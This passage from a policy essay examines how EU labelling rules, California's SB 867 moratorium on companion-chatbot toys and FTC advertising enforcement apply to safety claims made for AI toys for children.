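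The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority created them or they rest on a certification scheme that meets set conditions. The scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms, have a procedure for withdrawing the label, and use a monitor that is independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner. AIUC-1, whose owner runs the tests and hasn't published what follows a failed one, would have difficulty meeting the last two conditions if they applied to AI safety. The directive covers environmental and social characteristics, so it probably wouldn't cover a seal for child-safe chatbots.

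Rules like these would stop a talking-toy company from printing "child-safe AI" on a box beside a shield logo it designed itself. They would also stop it from advertising a whole toy bear as safe because its fabric passed a flammability test. But nobody has defined excellent performance for a toy's conversation. Until someone does, a ban on unsupported general claims would in effect prohibit calling any AI toy safe. That may be the right result for now, given how often these toys have failed, provided companies could still publish specific test results.

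A second EU proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by requiring an accredited independent verifier to check an environmental claim before a company could use it. The European Commission proposed it in 2023 but said in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw it, partly because lawmakers wanted to cover companies with fewer than ten employees. Negotiations stopped, and the proposal does not appear to have become law. Many makers of AI toys are about that small, so a requirement to check every claim in advance would probably meet the same objection.

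### California's pause on chatbot toys

California has instead banned sales from January 1, 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell a toy for children under 16 that includes a companion chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 10, 2026, and it expires on January 1, 2031. Enforcement is through civil lawsuits, in which people can seek injunctions, damages and legal fees, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867* (2026).

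The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A toy bear that meets this definition is illegal even if it has passed 3,000 test conversations. The ban might not cover a talking encyclopedia that keeps no memory of each child, even if it explains how to light a match. Some makers may try to avoid the ban by removing their toys' memory, and courts would then have to decide whether the toys are still companion chatbots.

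Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that banning toys regardless of their safeguards removes any incentive to compete on safety. This is largely right about sales in California while the ban lasts. A company could still benefit from selling a safer toy elsewhere, and one that hopes to return to California in 2031 has some reason to prepare.

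*First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, presents the law as a pause that gives the state time to write proper protections. A pause makes sense if nobody yet knows how to test the toys adequately, because parents then don't have to rely on claims they can't check. But the act doesn't order any agency to write a standard or run a test. If nobody does so before the pause ends in 2031, the toys could return with the same unsupported claims.

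On the day he approved SB 867, Newsom also signed a law that leaves chatbots on the market but regulates how they treat minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the law's time limits, mandatory safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An operator's safeguards matter under this law, but a toy maker can't use evidence of good safeguards to get permission to sell under SB 867.

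### Late cases, vague praise and silence

Advertising law usually acts after people have bought the product. The Workado settlement took about four months to go from proposed to final, not counting the investigation before it. FoloToy began selling Kumma again after about a week. A case that started on the day of FoloToy's announcement would almost certainly have ended after Christmas, too late to help parents deciding whether to buy the toy.

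Enforcement cases are also rare. Suppose one misleading safety claim in 200 leads to enforcement, which costs the company $100,000 in legal fees and lost sales. The expected cost of making such a claim is then $500, far less than the cost of a good test. These figures are invented, but the real chance would have to be many times higher before the threat of enforcement alone would justify paying for 200 hour-long test conversations. Competitors and consumer groups can raise the chance of enforcement by sending the FTC their transcripts, which spares its staff much of the work.

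Vague praise is mostly exempt, because the FTC's rule applies to objective assertions, and British and EU law also allow for obvious exaggeration. Curio's phrase "meticulously designed to protect kids" falls somewhere between vague praise and an objective assertion. A lawyer could call it an opinion, but a regulator might reply that it implies at least some careful design work and ask to see it.

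Stricter enforcement could push careful companies to replace specific claims with vague ones. A company that publishes "two failures in 200 hour-long conversations" gives the FTC a claim to investigate and its competitors a figure to attack, while one that writes "made with love for curious minds" gives them almost nothing. Food advertising shows that consumers can lose useful information when companies avoid specific claims. Before the mid-1980s, US rules discouraged cereal makers from linking fiber to a lower risk of cancer. The FTC economists Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios found that people ate more high-fiber cereal once companies began to advertise the link.

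Regulators can reduce the problem by pursuing broad claims first and treating honest, qualified figures leniently. The Pfizer factors allow this, since they include the benefits of a truthful claim and the cost of proving it. Lawmakers could also require every seller of a talking toy to publish results from the same few tests, so that companies could no longer gain by withholding them.

Even under current law, a toy company can't avoid making claims altogether. It has to tell parents what age the toy is for, and the FTC could ask what evidence supports the "3+" on a talking bear's box.
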